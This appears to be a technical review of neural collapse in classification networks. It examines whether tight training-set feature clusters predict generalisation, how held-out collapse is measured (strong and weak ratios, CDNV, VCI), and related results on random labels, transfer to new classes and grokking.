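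Gao and colleagues suggest that some assignments suit the data better than others. For example, it might help to put cats nearer to dogs than to vehicles. This is impossible in an exact simplex, where all pairs of corners are equally far apart. They respond that real networks don't collapse exactly, and they found large differences between the margins of different pairs of classes.

A simpler explanation is that the versions amount to different starting weights. Gao and colleagues place a linear layer with weight matrix A just below the frozen classifier, so the scores are MᵀA g(x), where M contains the corners and g(x) is the output of the layers below. Rotating the simplex by a matrix Q changes the scores to MᵀQᵀA g(x), which is the same as keeping the simplex and starting the linear layer at QᵀA. SGD and weight decay work the same way in every direction, so the two versions stay equivalent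 throughout training. Reassigning the classes to different corners of an exact simplex is also a rotation or reflection, so the same argument applies. Fixing the random seed does not remove this difference in starting weights.

The experiment therefore supports the claim that collapse does not determine test accuracy, but it is only weak evidence that the assignment of classes to corners matters. The assignment could matter in runs with fewer feature dimensions, such as those using six dimensions for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. A simplex with ten corners doesn't fit in six dimensions, so some classes may have closer neighbours than others.

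A second bound from Gao and colleagues gives a better idea of what might separate good networks from bad ones. It assumes that moving an image by a distance r moves its features by at most Lr, where L now measures how steeply the features change. A new image is then classified correctly if it lies within

ε = γ_{yy'} / (L |w_y − w_{y'}|)

of a training image of its own class y, for every other class y'. The bound counts how many balls of radius ε it takes to cover all the images of a class. If the number is small compared with the size of the training set, most new images will have a close enough neighbour. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of data this requires grows exponentially with the dimension of the images, so the bound is only practical for data with few dimensions.

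Under random labels, very similar images often have different labels. Two training images with different labels must be at least 2ε apart, because their score gaps differ by at least 2γ. Similar images with different labels therefore require a small ε, which makes the number of balls too large for the bound to be useful. The features may change so steeply between training images that their collapse on the training set gives no information about the images in between. No measure of training-set collapse includes this steepness or the distance between images.

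### What a defence of collapse can still claim

Mixon and colleagues argue, more cautiously than the discoverers of collapse, that if the feature map generalises, collapse helps the classifier generalise too. If a new image of class k has features near m_k, the classifier will probably still choose class k, because the simplex leaves as much room as possible around each mean.

The arrangement of the class means can make a real difference to accuracy on new images. Suppose three means of length 1 lie in a plane, and the features of new images have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each direction. If the means form a simplex, 120 degrees apart, the boundary between two classes is 0.87 from each mean, and the chance of crossing it is about 0.2%. If two of the means are only 60 degrees apart, the boundary between them is 0.5 from each, and the chance rises to about 4.8%.

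Random-label experiments don't refute this argument, because random labels violate its condition. We can't tell from collapse on the training set whether the condition holds, since collapse occurs whether it holds or not. We would have to look at the features of new images.

Collapse could also be linked to generalisation indirectly. Gao and colleagues describe work by Galanti, György and Hutter as showing that collapse helps networks generalise to new examples and even to new classes. Networks trained on real data could show such a link even though memorising networks also collapse. Suppose that stronger weight decay increases collapse and, for separate reasons, improves test accuracy. Among networks trained on the same true labels with different amounts of weight decay, tighter clusters would then accompany higher accuracy. Collapse would predict accuracy within that group without causing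 the improvement, and it would stop being a useful predictor if the labels were replaced with random ones.

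## How to measure collapse on held-out data

The features of new images can form tight clusters even when many of the images are in the wrong cluster, so a measure of held-out collapse has to specify where each image's features should be. Hui and colleagues distinguish a strong form of collapse, in which the features of every new image are at the point for its correct class, from a weak form, in which they may be at the point for any class.

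### Definitions for a fixed training set

Let S be a training set of N examples drawn from a distribution D of images and labels, and let h_t(x) be the features of image x after t steps of SGD on S. Training-set collapse means that there are K distinct points μ_1, …, μ_K such that, for every training example x_i with label y_i,

h_t(x_i) → μ_{y_i} as t → ∞.

Weak held-out collapse applies to new images from D. For every N, and for almost every training set of that size, there must be K distinct points such that the features of almost every new image converge to one of them. Strong held-out collapse also fixes which point it is:

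h_t(x) → μ_{y*(x)} as t → ∞,

where y*(x) is the most probable label for x under D. If 70% of people would label a blurred photograph a cat and 30% a dog, y*(x) is "cat", whatever label the dataset happens to record. A classifier that always outputs y*(x) is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other classifier has a lower expected error.

In all three definitions, N stays fixed while training time grows. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, let the number of examples grow instead. For two classes i and j, they measure the class-distance normalised variance (CDNV),

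V = (Var_i + Var_j) / (2 |μ_i − μ_j|²),

where Var_i is the mean squared distance of class i's features from their mean μ_i. They prove that, with high probability,

V on new data ≤ (V on training data + B)(1 + A)².

A and B depend on how far averages over the training examples differ from averages over the whole distribution, and typically shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples per class, as long as the class means stay apart. Galanti and colleagues conclude that collapse generalises to new examples. Hui and colleagues reply that this does not meet their definition of held-out collapse, and that letting N go to infinity would hide most of what is interesting about learning from limited data.

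Both sides can be right about the same network. Suppose that, after unlimited training on N examples, the held-out spread always levels off at 100/√N. The spread would be 1 for 10,000 examples and 0.1 for a million, so collecting more data could make it as small as we like. But it would never reach zero for any fixed training set, so Hui and colleagues would say that the network does not collapse on held-out data.

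### Three ratios and their centres

Nobody can train for an infinite number of steps, so Hui and colleagues measure how close the features have come to a set of centres. Their ratios all have the form of the variability ratio but differ in the examples and centres used.

| Ratio | Examples | Centres | Centre for each example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Training set | Class means of the training set | The one for its label |
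| Strong | Held-out set | Class means of the held-out set | The one for its label |
| Weak | Held-out set | k-means centres of the held-out features | The nearest one |

The k-means algorithm searches for the K centres that give the smallest mean squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. It uses no labels. The numerator of the weak ratio should therefore be the average over held-out images of

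min_k |h_t(x) − c_k|²,

where c_1, …, c_K are the k-means centres. The formula that Hui and colleagues print has "arg min" in place of "min". Taken literally, this would average the index numbers of the nearest centres, not the distances to them.

Hui and colleagues compute all the centres at the final training step T and keep them fixed when they plot the ratios for earlier steps. An early value therefore combines the spread of a cluster with its distance from its final position. If all points in one class are at 0.5 and all points in the other are at −0.5 at some step, and the classes finish at 1 and −1, the earlier ratio is 0.5²/1² = 0.25, even though neither class has any spread. At step T, the training ratio is the ordinary variability ratio.

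The strong ratio also differs slightly from the strong definition because it uses each image's recorded label rather than its most probable one. Suppose that two classes are equally common, every image lands exactly on the point for its most probable class (1 or −1), and 10% of the images in each recorded class most probably belong to the other class. The recorded class means are then 0.8 and −0.8, and the mean squared distance from the class mean is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The strong ratio is therefore 0.36/0.64, or about 0.56, which is far from zero even though collapse is perfect under the strong definition.

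### Tight clusters with the wrong images in them

The strong and weak ratios can be far apart. Suppose, for example, that the features are single numbers, with held-out class A at 0.8 and −0.6 and held-out class B at −0.8 and 0.6.

The class means are 0.1 and −0.1, and their average is 0. Every feature lies 0.7 from its class mean, so the numerator of the strong ratio is 0.7² = 0.49. The denominator is 0.1² = 0.01, so the strong ratio is 49.

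The k-means algorithm puts 0.8 and 0.6 in one cluster and −0.8 and −0.6 in the other, with centres at 0.7 and −0.7. Every feature lies 0.1 from its nearest centre, so the weak ratio is 0.01/0.49, or about 0.02. The clusters are tight, but each contains one image from each class. If the network assigns class A to the right-hand cluster and class B to the left-hand one, it misclassifies half of the images.

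The weak ratio can be small even when the features don't form separate clusters. If features are spread evenly along a line segment, k-means with K centres cuts the segment into K equal pieces, and the weak ratio is 1/(K² − 1), or about 0.01 for ten classes. The ratio is larger for features that vary in more directions, but it still needs to be compared with the ratio for unclustered features of similar shape.

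### The strong ratio when labels carry no information

To interpret the strong ratio, we also need to know how large it would be if the held-out labels had nothing to do with the features. Hui and colleagues don't give this baseline, but we can derive it.

Take n held-out images in each of K classes, and let σ² be the average squared distance of a feature vector from the mean of the whole distribution. If the labels are unrelated to the features, each class is just a random sample of n images. Its mean misses the overall mean by a squared distance of about σ²/n. Measured from the average of the K class means, the squared distance is slightly smaller, (σ²/n)(K − 1)/K. The spread within each class, measured from the class's own mean, is σ²(n − 1)/n. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives

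strong ratio ≈ (n − 1)K/(K − 1).

The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images in each of ten classes, so the baseline is 999 × 10/9 = 1,110. Hui and colleagues used 1,500 test images per class from SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, which gives a baseline of about 1,666. With ten images per class, the baseline is 10. A ratio of 10 would therefore be no better than chance with ten images per class, but with 1,000 or 1,500 it would show a clear relation between features and labels.

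The four-point example has a baseline of only 2, so its value of 49 is an accident of a tiny sample. With 500 images at each of the four positions, the ratio would still be 49, but the baseline would rise to 1,998, so the class means would differ by much more than chance would explain. Yet the nearest-class-mean classifier would get only half the images right. A ratio well below the baseline shows that the features contain some information about the labels, but not that the network's decision rule can use it.

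### Which labels the held-out images carry

After a network is trained on random labels, researchers can measure collapse on held-out images using either the images' true labels or new random ones. A ratio that indicates strong collapse is hard to interpret unless the paper states which labels it used.

With fresh random labels, the ratio will be close to the baseline for any network, because nothing in an image can predict its label. Even a network that classified every CIFAR-10 test image correctly would score about 1,110 if the test labels were randomised. A ratio near the baseline on such labels therefore cannot show that training on random labels damaged the features.

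When the held-out images are grouped by their true labels, the ratio measures whether a network trained on random labels still places images of similar objects near each other. Photographs of ships often contain a lot of blue, and such a network may respond to the colour. The ratio could then fall well below 1,110 while the network's accuracy stayed at chance. It therefore makes sense to use true labels on the held-out images for both networks when comparing one trained on true labels with one trained on random labels.

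The centres must then be the means of the held-out classes. In a network trained on random labels, the training mean for "frog" is the average of an arbitrary set of images, so there is no reason to expect new images of frogs to fall near it. The weak ratio avoids this problem because it uses no labels.

### Why strong collapse is out of reach

By definition, strong held-out collapse must hold for every training set size, including N = 10. Hui and colleagues point out that one could then extract a Bayes-optimal classifier from a network trained on ten examples. Every new image would map to the point for its most probable class, so anyone who knew which class each point represented could classify the image optimally.

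If ten classes are equally common, the chance that ten random examples include every class is 10!/10¹⁰, or about 0.04%. The network would therefore almost always have to gather the images of some class at a separate point without having seen an example of it. Kothapalli also considers the strong form too rigid a requirement.

Training-set collapse does not have this problem. A flexible network can gather ten training examples at the right points as easily as 50,000, because it is trained on the label of each one. Requiring collapse at every training-set size N is therefore a mild condition for training examples but an impossible one for new examples, at least when the network has to learn the classes from data.

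Even if we required strong collapse only above some large N, the network would still have to match the best possible classifier exactly, including on images near the boundary between two classes.

### Weak collapse and the one-hot layer

Weak collapse doesn't require correct answers, so it could hold for a network trained on ten examples. Hui and colleagues still think it is unlikely in ordinary training, because the network would have to map a continuous range of images to a few separate points.

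At any finite training step, a network's features change continuously with its input. If a chain of plausible images leads gradually from a frog to a truck, the features of those images must trace a path between the two endpoints. The intermediate features can only disappear in the limit, as training continues indefinitely. For example, let the input x be a single number and the feature be tanh(tx). As t grows, the feature tends to 1 for every positive x and to −1 for every negative x, but its slope at zero is t, which grows without bound. If weight decay keeps the weights bounded, the slope stays bounded too, so the network cannot reach exact weak collapse with two or more points on a connected range of images.

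Changing a network after training is enough to produce weak collapse. Hui and colleagues start with a trained classifier f and add layers that convert its decision into a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the position of the chosen class and 0 everywhere else. With three classes, an image that f assigns to the second class gets the vector (0, 1, 0). These vectors become the last-layer features, so every training or held-out image maps exactly to one of K points, where K is the number of classes.

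The new network makes the same decisions as f, so it has the same test accuracy. If f had only memorised random labels, the new network would have a weak ratio of zero but only chance accuracy on new images. Kothapalli notes that a network could send every test image to the wrong point and still satisfy the weak definition. If f fits all its training labels, the one-hot features also collapse perfectly on the training set. So even weak held-out collapse and training-set collapse together don't show that a network generalises.

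The strong ratio of a one-hot network depends on how well f classifies new images, but it adds little to the test accuracy. When features are already at K points, the ratio is just another measure of how often the network confuses the classes. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and f gets 85% of the images in each class right and spreads its errors evenly over the other nine. The mean squared distance of the features from their class means is then 0.275, the mean squared distance of the class means from the global mean is 0.625, and the strong ratio is 0.44. At 95% accuracy, the ratio would be 0.12.

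### Training centres or held-out centres

Hui and colleagues require only that the K points exist, not that they are the training class means. This leaves a gap in the strong definition.

Suppose the training means are 1 for class A and −1 for class B, but held-out images of A land at −1.1 and −0.9 and those of B at 1.1 and 0.9. The strong ratio, measured from the held-out class means, is 0.01, which suggests almost perfect strong collapse, yet the network gets every image wrong. Strong collapse guarantees good accuracy only if the points where the held-out classes gather match the ones the classifier learned, or if someone uses new labelled images to work out which class each point represents.

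Using the training means as centres solves this problem. The mean squared distance of A's held-out features from 1 is 4.01, and B's is the same by symmetry, so the ratio becomes 4.01. In general, the mean squared distance from a training mean is the spread around the held-out mean plus the squared distance between the two means. Reporting both terms would show whether the features of new images are spread out or have moved as a group.

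A paper has to state which examples it used to measure collapse. *Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), which is about adapting trained networks to new conditions, reports collapse measures on training data for most of its datasets but uses the validation set for ImageNet because of hardware limits. A difference in collapse between ImageNet and the other datasets could therefore come from the change of split.

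### Sample size and normalisation

Small held-out samples make the strong ratio too low, so collapse looks stronger than it is. Random errors push the class means apart, and each mean sits closer to the few images used to compute it. With ten classes and a ratio of 100 for the whole distribution, 1,000 images per class give a measured ratio of about 92, and 100 per class give about 52. For ratios near 1, the effect is small unless there are very few images. Using the same number of images per class is safest when comparing held-out and training-set collapse.

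The measured collapse also depends on the formula. Xu and Liu (2023), in *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks*, trained a ResNet50 on ImageNet and split the spread within classes into two parts. The spread in directions along which the class means differ fell steadily, while the spread in the remaining directions kept growing. The covariance formula, trace(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)/K, excludes the second part, so it can indicate a different degree of collapse than the variability ratio does for the same network.

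Xu and Liu also found the covariance formula numerically unstable. In their ImageNet network, the 999th eigenvalue of Σ_B was only about 0.002. The pseudo-inverse turns it into 500, so a little spread in that direction can dominate the result. They propose a variability collapse index,

VCI = 1 − trace(Σ_T⁺ Σ_B) / rank(Σ_B),

where Σ_T = Σ_W + Σ_B. It is 0 for fully collapsed features, and 0.98 for the four-point example. Stretching or skewing the feature space does not change it, which makes sense if the aim is to measure how well a new linear classifier could use the features.

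The index overstates collapse when the held-out set is small. If the labels are unrelated to the features, its expected value is 1 − p/(M − 1), where M is the number of images and p, which must be below M, is the number of independent directions in the features. For 512 directions, this is 0.95 with 10,000 images but 0.49 with 1,000. The features look half collapsed in the second case because linear regression with 512 features can fit about half of the variation in 1,000 arbitrary labels.

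The CDNV needs no matrix inverse, and *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse* (2022) recommends it because it takes less computation than the covariance formula. For ten classes of equal spread whose means form an exact simplex, the average CDNV over all pairs is 0.45 times the variability ratio. But the average is sensitive to pairs of classes that lie close together. If each class has a variance of 0.1 and most pairs of means are a squared distance of 20/9 apart, those pairs each have a CDNV of 0.045. A single pair at a squared distance of 0.01 has a CDNV of 10, which raises the average over all 45 pairs about sixfold.

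*Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* instead divides the spread within classes by the squared length of the longest feature vector. Unlike the variability ratio, this measure goes to zero if every image lands on the same point. That makes it a cleaner measure of spread alone, but a small value doesn't mean the classes are separate. It also depends on the origin. In the four-point example it is 0.49/0.64, or 0.77, but adding 10 to every feature lowers it to 0.004. The variability ratio stays at 49 after that shift, which the classifier's offsets could cancel.

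### Augmentation and the choice of checkpoint

Data augmentation makes it harder to separate training examples from new ones. Hui and colleagues avoided this problem by training without it. A common augmentation for CIFAR-10 pads each image by four pixels on each side, crops it back to its original size at random and flips it half the time. This produces 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 versions of each image, so in 200 epochs the network trains on the original version only about once. A training ratio measured on the original images will therefore differ from one measured on the augmented ones, and a paper should state which it used. Altered copies of training images are not held-out data, even if the network never trained on those exact copies.

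The length of training matters because collapse is defined in the limit of long training. Hui and colleagues trained for 80,000 steps with 128 images per step, which is about 205 epochs on the full CIFAR-10 training set. On a quarter of the data, the same number of steps would be about 819 epochs. To compare training sets of different sizes, they stopped each run when the training loss reached 10⁻⁶ rather than after a fixed number of steps or epochs.

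A curve that has levelled off may not have reached its limit. Hui and colleagues reduced the learning rate on a cosine schedule, so it was down to about 2.4% of its initial value with a tenth of the training steps left. The features might have stopped changing because the updates had become tiny. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest held-out ratio would also introduce bias, unless the final measurement used different images from those used to choose the checkpoint.

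### How small a ratio counts as collapse

No agreed threshold separates collapsed features from spread-out ones. Kothapalli argues that this has led to contradictory claims. He notes that the held-out values Hui and colleagues found for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 are similar to training values for a ResNet152 on ImageNet. The two sets of values may not be directly comparable if the ImageNet values come from Papyan and colleagues, who used the covariance formula. Even so, a value that counts as collapse on one dataset may not on another.

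One way to choose a threshold is to ask what a given ratio guarantees about accuracy. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* proves a bound on test error that depends on the spread of new features and how far their class means lie from the decision boundaries. Suppose that ten held-out class means form a simplex with vectors of length 1, that the classifier weights align with them, and that every class has the same spread s. For each wrong class, the squared distance from a mean to the boundary is 5/9, and the bound becomes

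test error ≤ 9s/(s + 5/9).

In this case, s is also the strong ratio. A value of 0.01 guarantees an error of at most 16%, but at 0.1 the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The true error could be much lower in both cases, because the bound allows for the worst possible distribution of features around each mean.

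## What held-out measurements have found

Networks usually cluster their training images much more tightly than new images. Hui and colleagues checked this on 15 combinations of network and dataset. They trained VGG11 and DenseNet201 on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, a ResNet50 on STL-10, and a ResNet18 on the other four datasets. Each run lasted 80,000 SGD steps without augmentation, continuing past zero training error until the training loss was close to zero.

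For the ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, Hui and colleagues tracked all three ratios. The training ratio fell towards zero, while the strong and weak held-out ratios levelled off well above it, with the weak ratio below the strong one. For the other combinations of network and dataset, they plotted only the strong ratio, because the strong and weak ratios generally behaved alike. The strong ratio never became negligible and always stayed far above the training ratio.

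Test errors alone explain part of this result, because misclassified images keep the ratio up just as training errors do. In a ten-class simplex, 15% test error forces a ratio of at least 0.08 when we measure from the training means. Hui and colleagues measured from the held-out means, which removes the strict lower limit because whole classes could swap places, but scattered errors still raise the ratio. The weak ratio is more informative here because mistakes alone don't raise it, since an image can land exactly on the wrong point. The weak ratio also stayed above zero, so the features of new images were spread out, and some were also in the wrong cluster.

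The training ratio also did not always get close to zero on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10. On STL-10, this was probably not due to too few epochs, because the dataset has only 5,000 labelled training images and 80,000 steps of 128 images amount to about 2,000 epochs. In preliminary experiments, adding randomness such as dropout, which switches off random units during training, often sped up collapse.

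Harder datasets seem to leave more spread within classes, even among training images. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) points out that in earlier collapse experiments, within-class variance was about a ten-thousandth of between-class variance on MNIST but exceeded it on a subset of ImageNet. A held-out ratio of the two variances therefore needs to be compared with the training ratio for the same network and dataset.

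Whether classes appear to tighten also depends on the measure used. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) reports training perceptrons with six hidden layers on four image datasets. The covariance measure of variation within classes fell by a factor of 100 to 1,000, but a topological measure of the same variation rose from 0.01–0.11 to 0.26–0.72. The rank correlation between the two measures was about −0.9 on three datasets and −0.21 on the fourth. Hui and colleagues used only distances from cluster centres, so their contrast between training and new images applies only to tightness measured that way.

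### Changing the size of the training set

Hui and colleagues also trained the ResNet18 on 12,500, 25,000, 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, stopping each run at the same training loss. With more training images, the held-out clusters became tighter and the training clusters looser. A VGG11 trained on subsets of FashionMNIST showed the same pattern. The network with the tightest training clusters was the one trained on the least data, and it generalised worst.

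The number of images used to compute each class mean can't explain the looser training clusters. Computing a mean from n images makes the measured spread too small by a fraction of 1/n, which is only 0.08% even for the smallest training set.

Equal training loss doesn't imply that features are equally spread out. With two classes, a score gap of 13.8 gives an example a loss of about 10⁻⁶, and a gap of 20.7 gives a loss of about 10⁻⁹. Both examples are fitted almost perfectly, yet their features may be far apart. A larger training set could reach the same average loss with a wider range of gaps.

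Hui and colleagues caution that the experiment compares networks after a finite amount of training. They expect that with unlimited training, the training ratio would reach zero for every training-set size, while the held-out ratio would still fall as the training set grew. The looser training clusters may therefore only mean that networks take longer to collapse on larger datasets. The reversal still matters in practice because all real networks are measured after finite training.

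### The case that collapse carries over to new images

Galanti and colleagues reach what sounds like the opposite conclusion, that collapse on the training set generalises to new images and even to new classes. Their bound on the class-distance normalised variance (CDNV), again, is

V on new data ≤ (V on training data + B)(1 + A)².

To see what A and B contain, let a be the distance between a class's mean feature over its training images and its mean over all possible images. Let q be the corresponding difference in average squared length. Then

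A = (a_i + a_j) / |μ_i − μ_j|,

B = average over the two classes of (q + 2|μ|a + a²) / |m_i − m_j|²,

where μ is a class mean over all images and m is one over the training images.

The proof has two steps. First, a variance is the average squared length minus the squared length of the mean, so the variance on all images exceeds the training variance by at most q + 2|μ|a + a², which gives B. Second, the distance between the two means is at most a_i + a_j smaller on all images than on the training images, which gives the factor (1 + A)².

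Suppose the means are 1 apart and have length 0.6, a and q are both 0.05, and the training CDNV is 0.001. Then A is 0.1, B is about 0.11, and the bound is 0.137. If the training clusters collapsed completely, the bound would drop only to 0.136. Further training on the same images therefore cannot lower the bound much unless it also reduces a and q.

Four times as many images per class would typically halve both quantities. Even if the training CDNV also doubled to 0.002, the bound would fall from 0.137 to 0.064. Hui and colleagues observed this combination of looser training clusters and tighter held-out ones, which is compatible with the theorem.

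Random labels show how much the bound depends on a and q. When labels are independent of the images, every class has the same distribution of images, so the class means over new images are all equal. The denominator of A is then zero and the bound is infinite, however tight the training clusters are. Training-set collapse leads to held-out collapse only if features behave similarly on training and new images, and a theory of generalisation mostly has to explain that similarity.

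### New classes

Galanti and colleagues treat each class as a random draw from a large collection of possible classes. They show that the expected CDNV between two classes absent from training is at most the average over the training classes plus terms that shrink roughly as 1/√l, where l is the number of training classes. Going from 5 training classes to 60 would cut those terms by a factor of about 3.5. The bound holds only if the means of every possible pair of classes, including unseen ones, stay some minimum distance apart, and they acknowledge that nothing ensures this.

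The CDNV, written V below, also limits the error on new classes. If someone has n labelled examples of each of k new classes and classifies by the nearest class mean, the expected error is at most 16(k − 1)V(1 + 1/n). With five classes and five examples of each, this is about 77V, which guarantees better accuracy than random guessing only if V is below about 0.01. If the features of each class are spread equally in all directions, the factor (1 + 1/n) becomes (1/p + 1/n), where p is the number of features. With 256 features and the same five classes and five examples, the guarantee holds for V up to about 0.06.

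Galanti and colleagues trained networks on between 5 and 60 classes, using photographs from Mini-ImageNet, CIFAR-FS and FC-100 and handwritten characters from EMNIST, with 20 random starts for each setting. During training, the CDNV fell for the training images, for new images of the same classes and for images of new classes. On Mini-ImageNet, it stayed about ten times as high for new images of the training classes as for the training images.

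Networks trained on more classes had looser clusters for those classes but tighter clusters for new ones. Their features also gave better accuracy when used to train a new linear classifier on five labelled images of each new class. A wide ResNet trained on Mini-ImageNet reached 72% accuracy this way on five new classes, where guessing gives 20%. Adding classes also added training images, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of variety and quantity. As in the sample-size experiment, tighter clusters on the training data did not indicate more useful features.

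### What each result supports

One team takes the limit in training time and the other in the number of examples, but their measurements largely agree. Both found that held-out variation falls but remains well above training variation, and Hui and colleagues also found that it falls further with more data.

Hui and colleagues show that, at ordinary dataset sizes, a network whose training features have nearly collapsed may still have widely spread features for new images. Measuring collapse on the training set is therefore no substitute for measuring it on held-out data. They haven't shown what would happen after unlimited training.

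The bound from Galanti and colleagues implies that held-out spread becomes small when there are enough images per class and the learned features have similar averages on training and new images. The bound stays above zero even when the training CDNV is zero, so it does not establish that collapse at a given dataset size makes a network generalise. Wu and Mondelli also work in the limit of growing data, but their guarantee concerns test error rather than the spread of features on new images.

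### Does held-out variation only restate test error?

Hui and colleagues raise an objection to their own sample-size experiment. If held-out clusters tighten whenever test error falls, measuring the clusters might add no information beyond the test error. They argue that a network with better test accuracy must "in some sense" have less held-out variation, because widely varying features would lead to noisy decisions. On this view, the correlation between tighter clusters and better accuracy is unsurprising and gives no reason to think that tighter clusters cause better generalisation.

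The overlap is large but not complete. Suppose two classes have means at 1 and −1 on a line, with the decision boundary at 0. One network puts new images of the first class at 0.9 and 1.1, and another puts them at 0.1 and 1.9, with the second class mirrored in both. Both networks classify every image correctly, but their strong ratios are 0.01 and 0.81. Half of the second network's images lie close to the boundary, where a small change could flip the decision.

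*Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022), a follow-up to the work of Galanti and colleagues, names the weaker property that both networks have, nearest class-centre separability. Features have this property when the nearest-class-mean rule classifies them correctly, however wide the clusters are. Accuracy depends on this property, and the ratio also indicates how large the margin is.

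But the network's confidence already contains much of that information. An image at 0.1 gets nearly equal scores for the two classes, so the network assigns each a probability near 50%. The cross-entropy loss on new images would show the difference between the two networks without anyone inspecting their features. Held-out variation is useful only if it provides information that the test error and test loss don't.

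The variability ratio includes variation that cannot change the network's decisions or probabilities. A ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 has 512 last-layer features, but the differences between its ten class scores depend on only nine directions in that space. Variation in the other 503 directions may make the ratio larger for reasons irrelevant to accuracy, but it may also reveal an unusual image that happens to receive a confident score.

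Distances can also describe individual images rather than a whole test set. *MahaVar* (2026) uses the geometry of collapsed classes as a reference for detecting inputs unlike the training data. It measures how much an input's distances to the different classes vary, after adjusting for the spread of the features. For example, without that adjustment, in an exact ten-class simplex with means of length 1, an image on a class mean is at distance 0 from that mean and 1.49 from the other nine, so the variance of its distances is 0.2. An image at the global mean is equally far from every class, so the variance is 0. Computing this variance does not require the image's label.

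The weak ratio doesn't need labels either, so someone could track it on the images a network receives after deployment. A sudden rise might mean the images have changed. The ratio could not replace an accuracy test, as the one-hot construction shows.

### Evidence across many networks

To test this directly, researchers would need to train many networks and check whether held-out variation predicts the generalisation gap (the difference between training and test accuracy) on a separate set of images. They would also need to show that this prediction is better than one made from held-out error and loss alone. The closest recent studies measure other things, so they don't test this directly.

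Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2025), in *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks*, measure alignment for each training example as the cosine between the last layer's weights and the direction in which a gradient step on that example would move them. A high average means that most examples push the weights further in the direction they already point. Across two architectures trained on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of label noise, higher maximum alignment went with higher test accuracy.

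Some of that correlation may reflect the label noise, which would lower both alignment and accuracy. The measure was also useful for deciding when to stop training. A vision transformer trained on clean CIFAR-10 reached 81.57% test accuracy when Hölzl and colleagues stopped at the point of highest alignment, against 81.10% when they set aside 10% of the data for validation, though the first network also had more training data. The study shows how networks could be compared, but it does not measure collapse.

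*Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) covers networks that predict numbers instead of classes. On six datasets, the networks that collapsed also had small gaps between training and test loss, and the paper concludes that collapse promotes generalisation. However, the collapse began only after both losses had stabilised, so it is hard to attribute the small gaps to collapse. A convincing comparison would also need similar networks that did not collapse.

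*Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) tracks a ratio, computed from the class scores, that has been proposed as a sign of generalisation. It compares one ResNet-18 trained normally on CIFAR-10 with another trained with a penalty that suppresses collapse. The ratio followed nearly the same path in both, though the two networks trained on different numbers of images, 50,000 and 40,000, which weakens the comparison slightly. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) also reports networks that generalise without collapsing at all.

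### Ranking test inputs without labels

Labelling test images is expensive, so engineers would like to start with the ones a network is most likely to get wrong. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses neural collapse to prioritise them. Its score measures how much the network's predictions for an input changed during training. The paper describes the method as measuring how far an input departs from the collapsed geometry, but the score does not use the distance between the input's features and the class means.

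The method first chooses 30 checkpoints, which are saved copies of the network from different epochs. For each candidate, it computes the cosines between all pairs of class weight vectors and takes their standard deviation, which is zero in a perfect simplex. It starts with the final checkpoint and repeatedly adds the one whose standard deviation differs most from those already chosen.

The second step compares each input's predicted probabilities at these checkpoints with the final ones. If the final network gives a picture 0.9 for "frog" and 0.1 for "truck", and an earlier one gave 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is half of 0.3 + 0.3, or 0.3. The method averages these distances for each input. It also measures how close the final network's top two probabilities are, puts both measures on a common scale, and adds them. It takes the inputs with the highest totals first.

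Liu and colleagues tested the ranking on 14 combinations of network and dataset, covering images and text. A score of 1 means every error comes before every correct prediction. The method had the best score on 13 of the 14 combinations. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it scored 0.952, compared with 0.942 for a ranking by the highest predicted probability and 0.528 for a random order.

One of the rival methods they tested ranks inputs by how far their internal activations lie from those of the training data. It averages 0.878 over the 14 combinations, while ranking by highest probability averages 0.883. Distance in feature space can therefore find errors without labels, but in these tests it did no better than the network's confidence.

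Collapse-based checkpoint selection raised the new method's average score from 0.888 to 0.909. When Liu and colleagues left out the final network's probabilities, the selection raised the average from 0.885 to 0.903. Just over half of that gain came from a single transformer trained on film reviews, whose score rose from 0.715 to 0.851. The selection lowered the score in four of the 14 cases.

The method also selects checkpoints for variety rather than collapse. It draws on the last 90% of checkpoints, so in a 100-epoch run it can choose epoch 11, which may come well before training error reaches zero. Any rule that picks varied checkpoints might work equally well, and evenly spaced ones would be a natural comparison. Liu and colleagues found that the ranking for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 improved from 0.81 with 10 early checkpoints to 0.94 with 100. They attribute this to stronger collapse,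 but the later networks had also trained for longer, and the method had more checkpoints to choose from.

The method requires saved checkpoints and takes longer than using the final probabilities. Ranking the test images for a ResNet-152 on TinyImageNet took 374 seconds, compared with 19 seconds for confidence-based methods. On images altered to fool the network, another method that learns from labelled errors ranked better on average, scoring 0.946 against 0.937.

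## Whether generalisation needs collapse

The random-label experiments show that a network can collapse without generalising. It is harder to find out whether a network can generalise without collapsing, because test accuracy and clustering usually improve over the same epochs in ordinary training.

Some training runs separate generalisation from collapse. In grokking, a network fits all its training examples early, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then quickly becomes good at them. Power and colleagues described this in 2022 in small networks that learned arithmetic. One task was addition modulo a prime number p, in which the network receives two numbers and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by p. For p = 7, the answer for 5 and 4 is 2. Researchers train the network on some of the possible sums and test it on the rest. A network that had only memorised its training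 sums would get about one in p of the others right.

During the delay, the network has memorised its training examples but has not yet generalised, so any property fully present then cannot be enough for generalisation. It could still be necessary, since a network may meet one requirement long before the others. To test whether collapse is necessary, researchers have to prevent it and check whether the network still generalises.

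### Clusters that tighten before the network generalises

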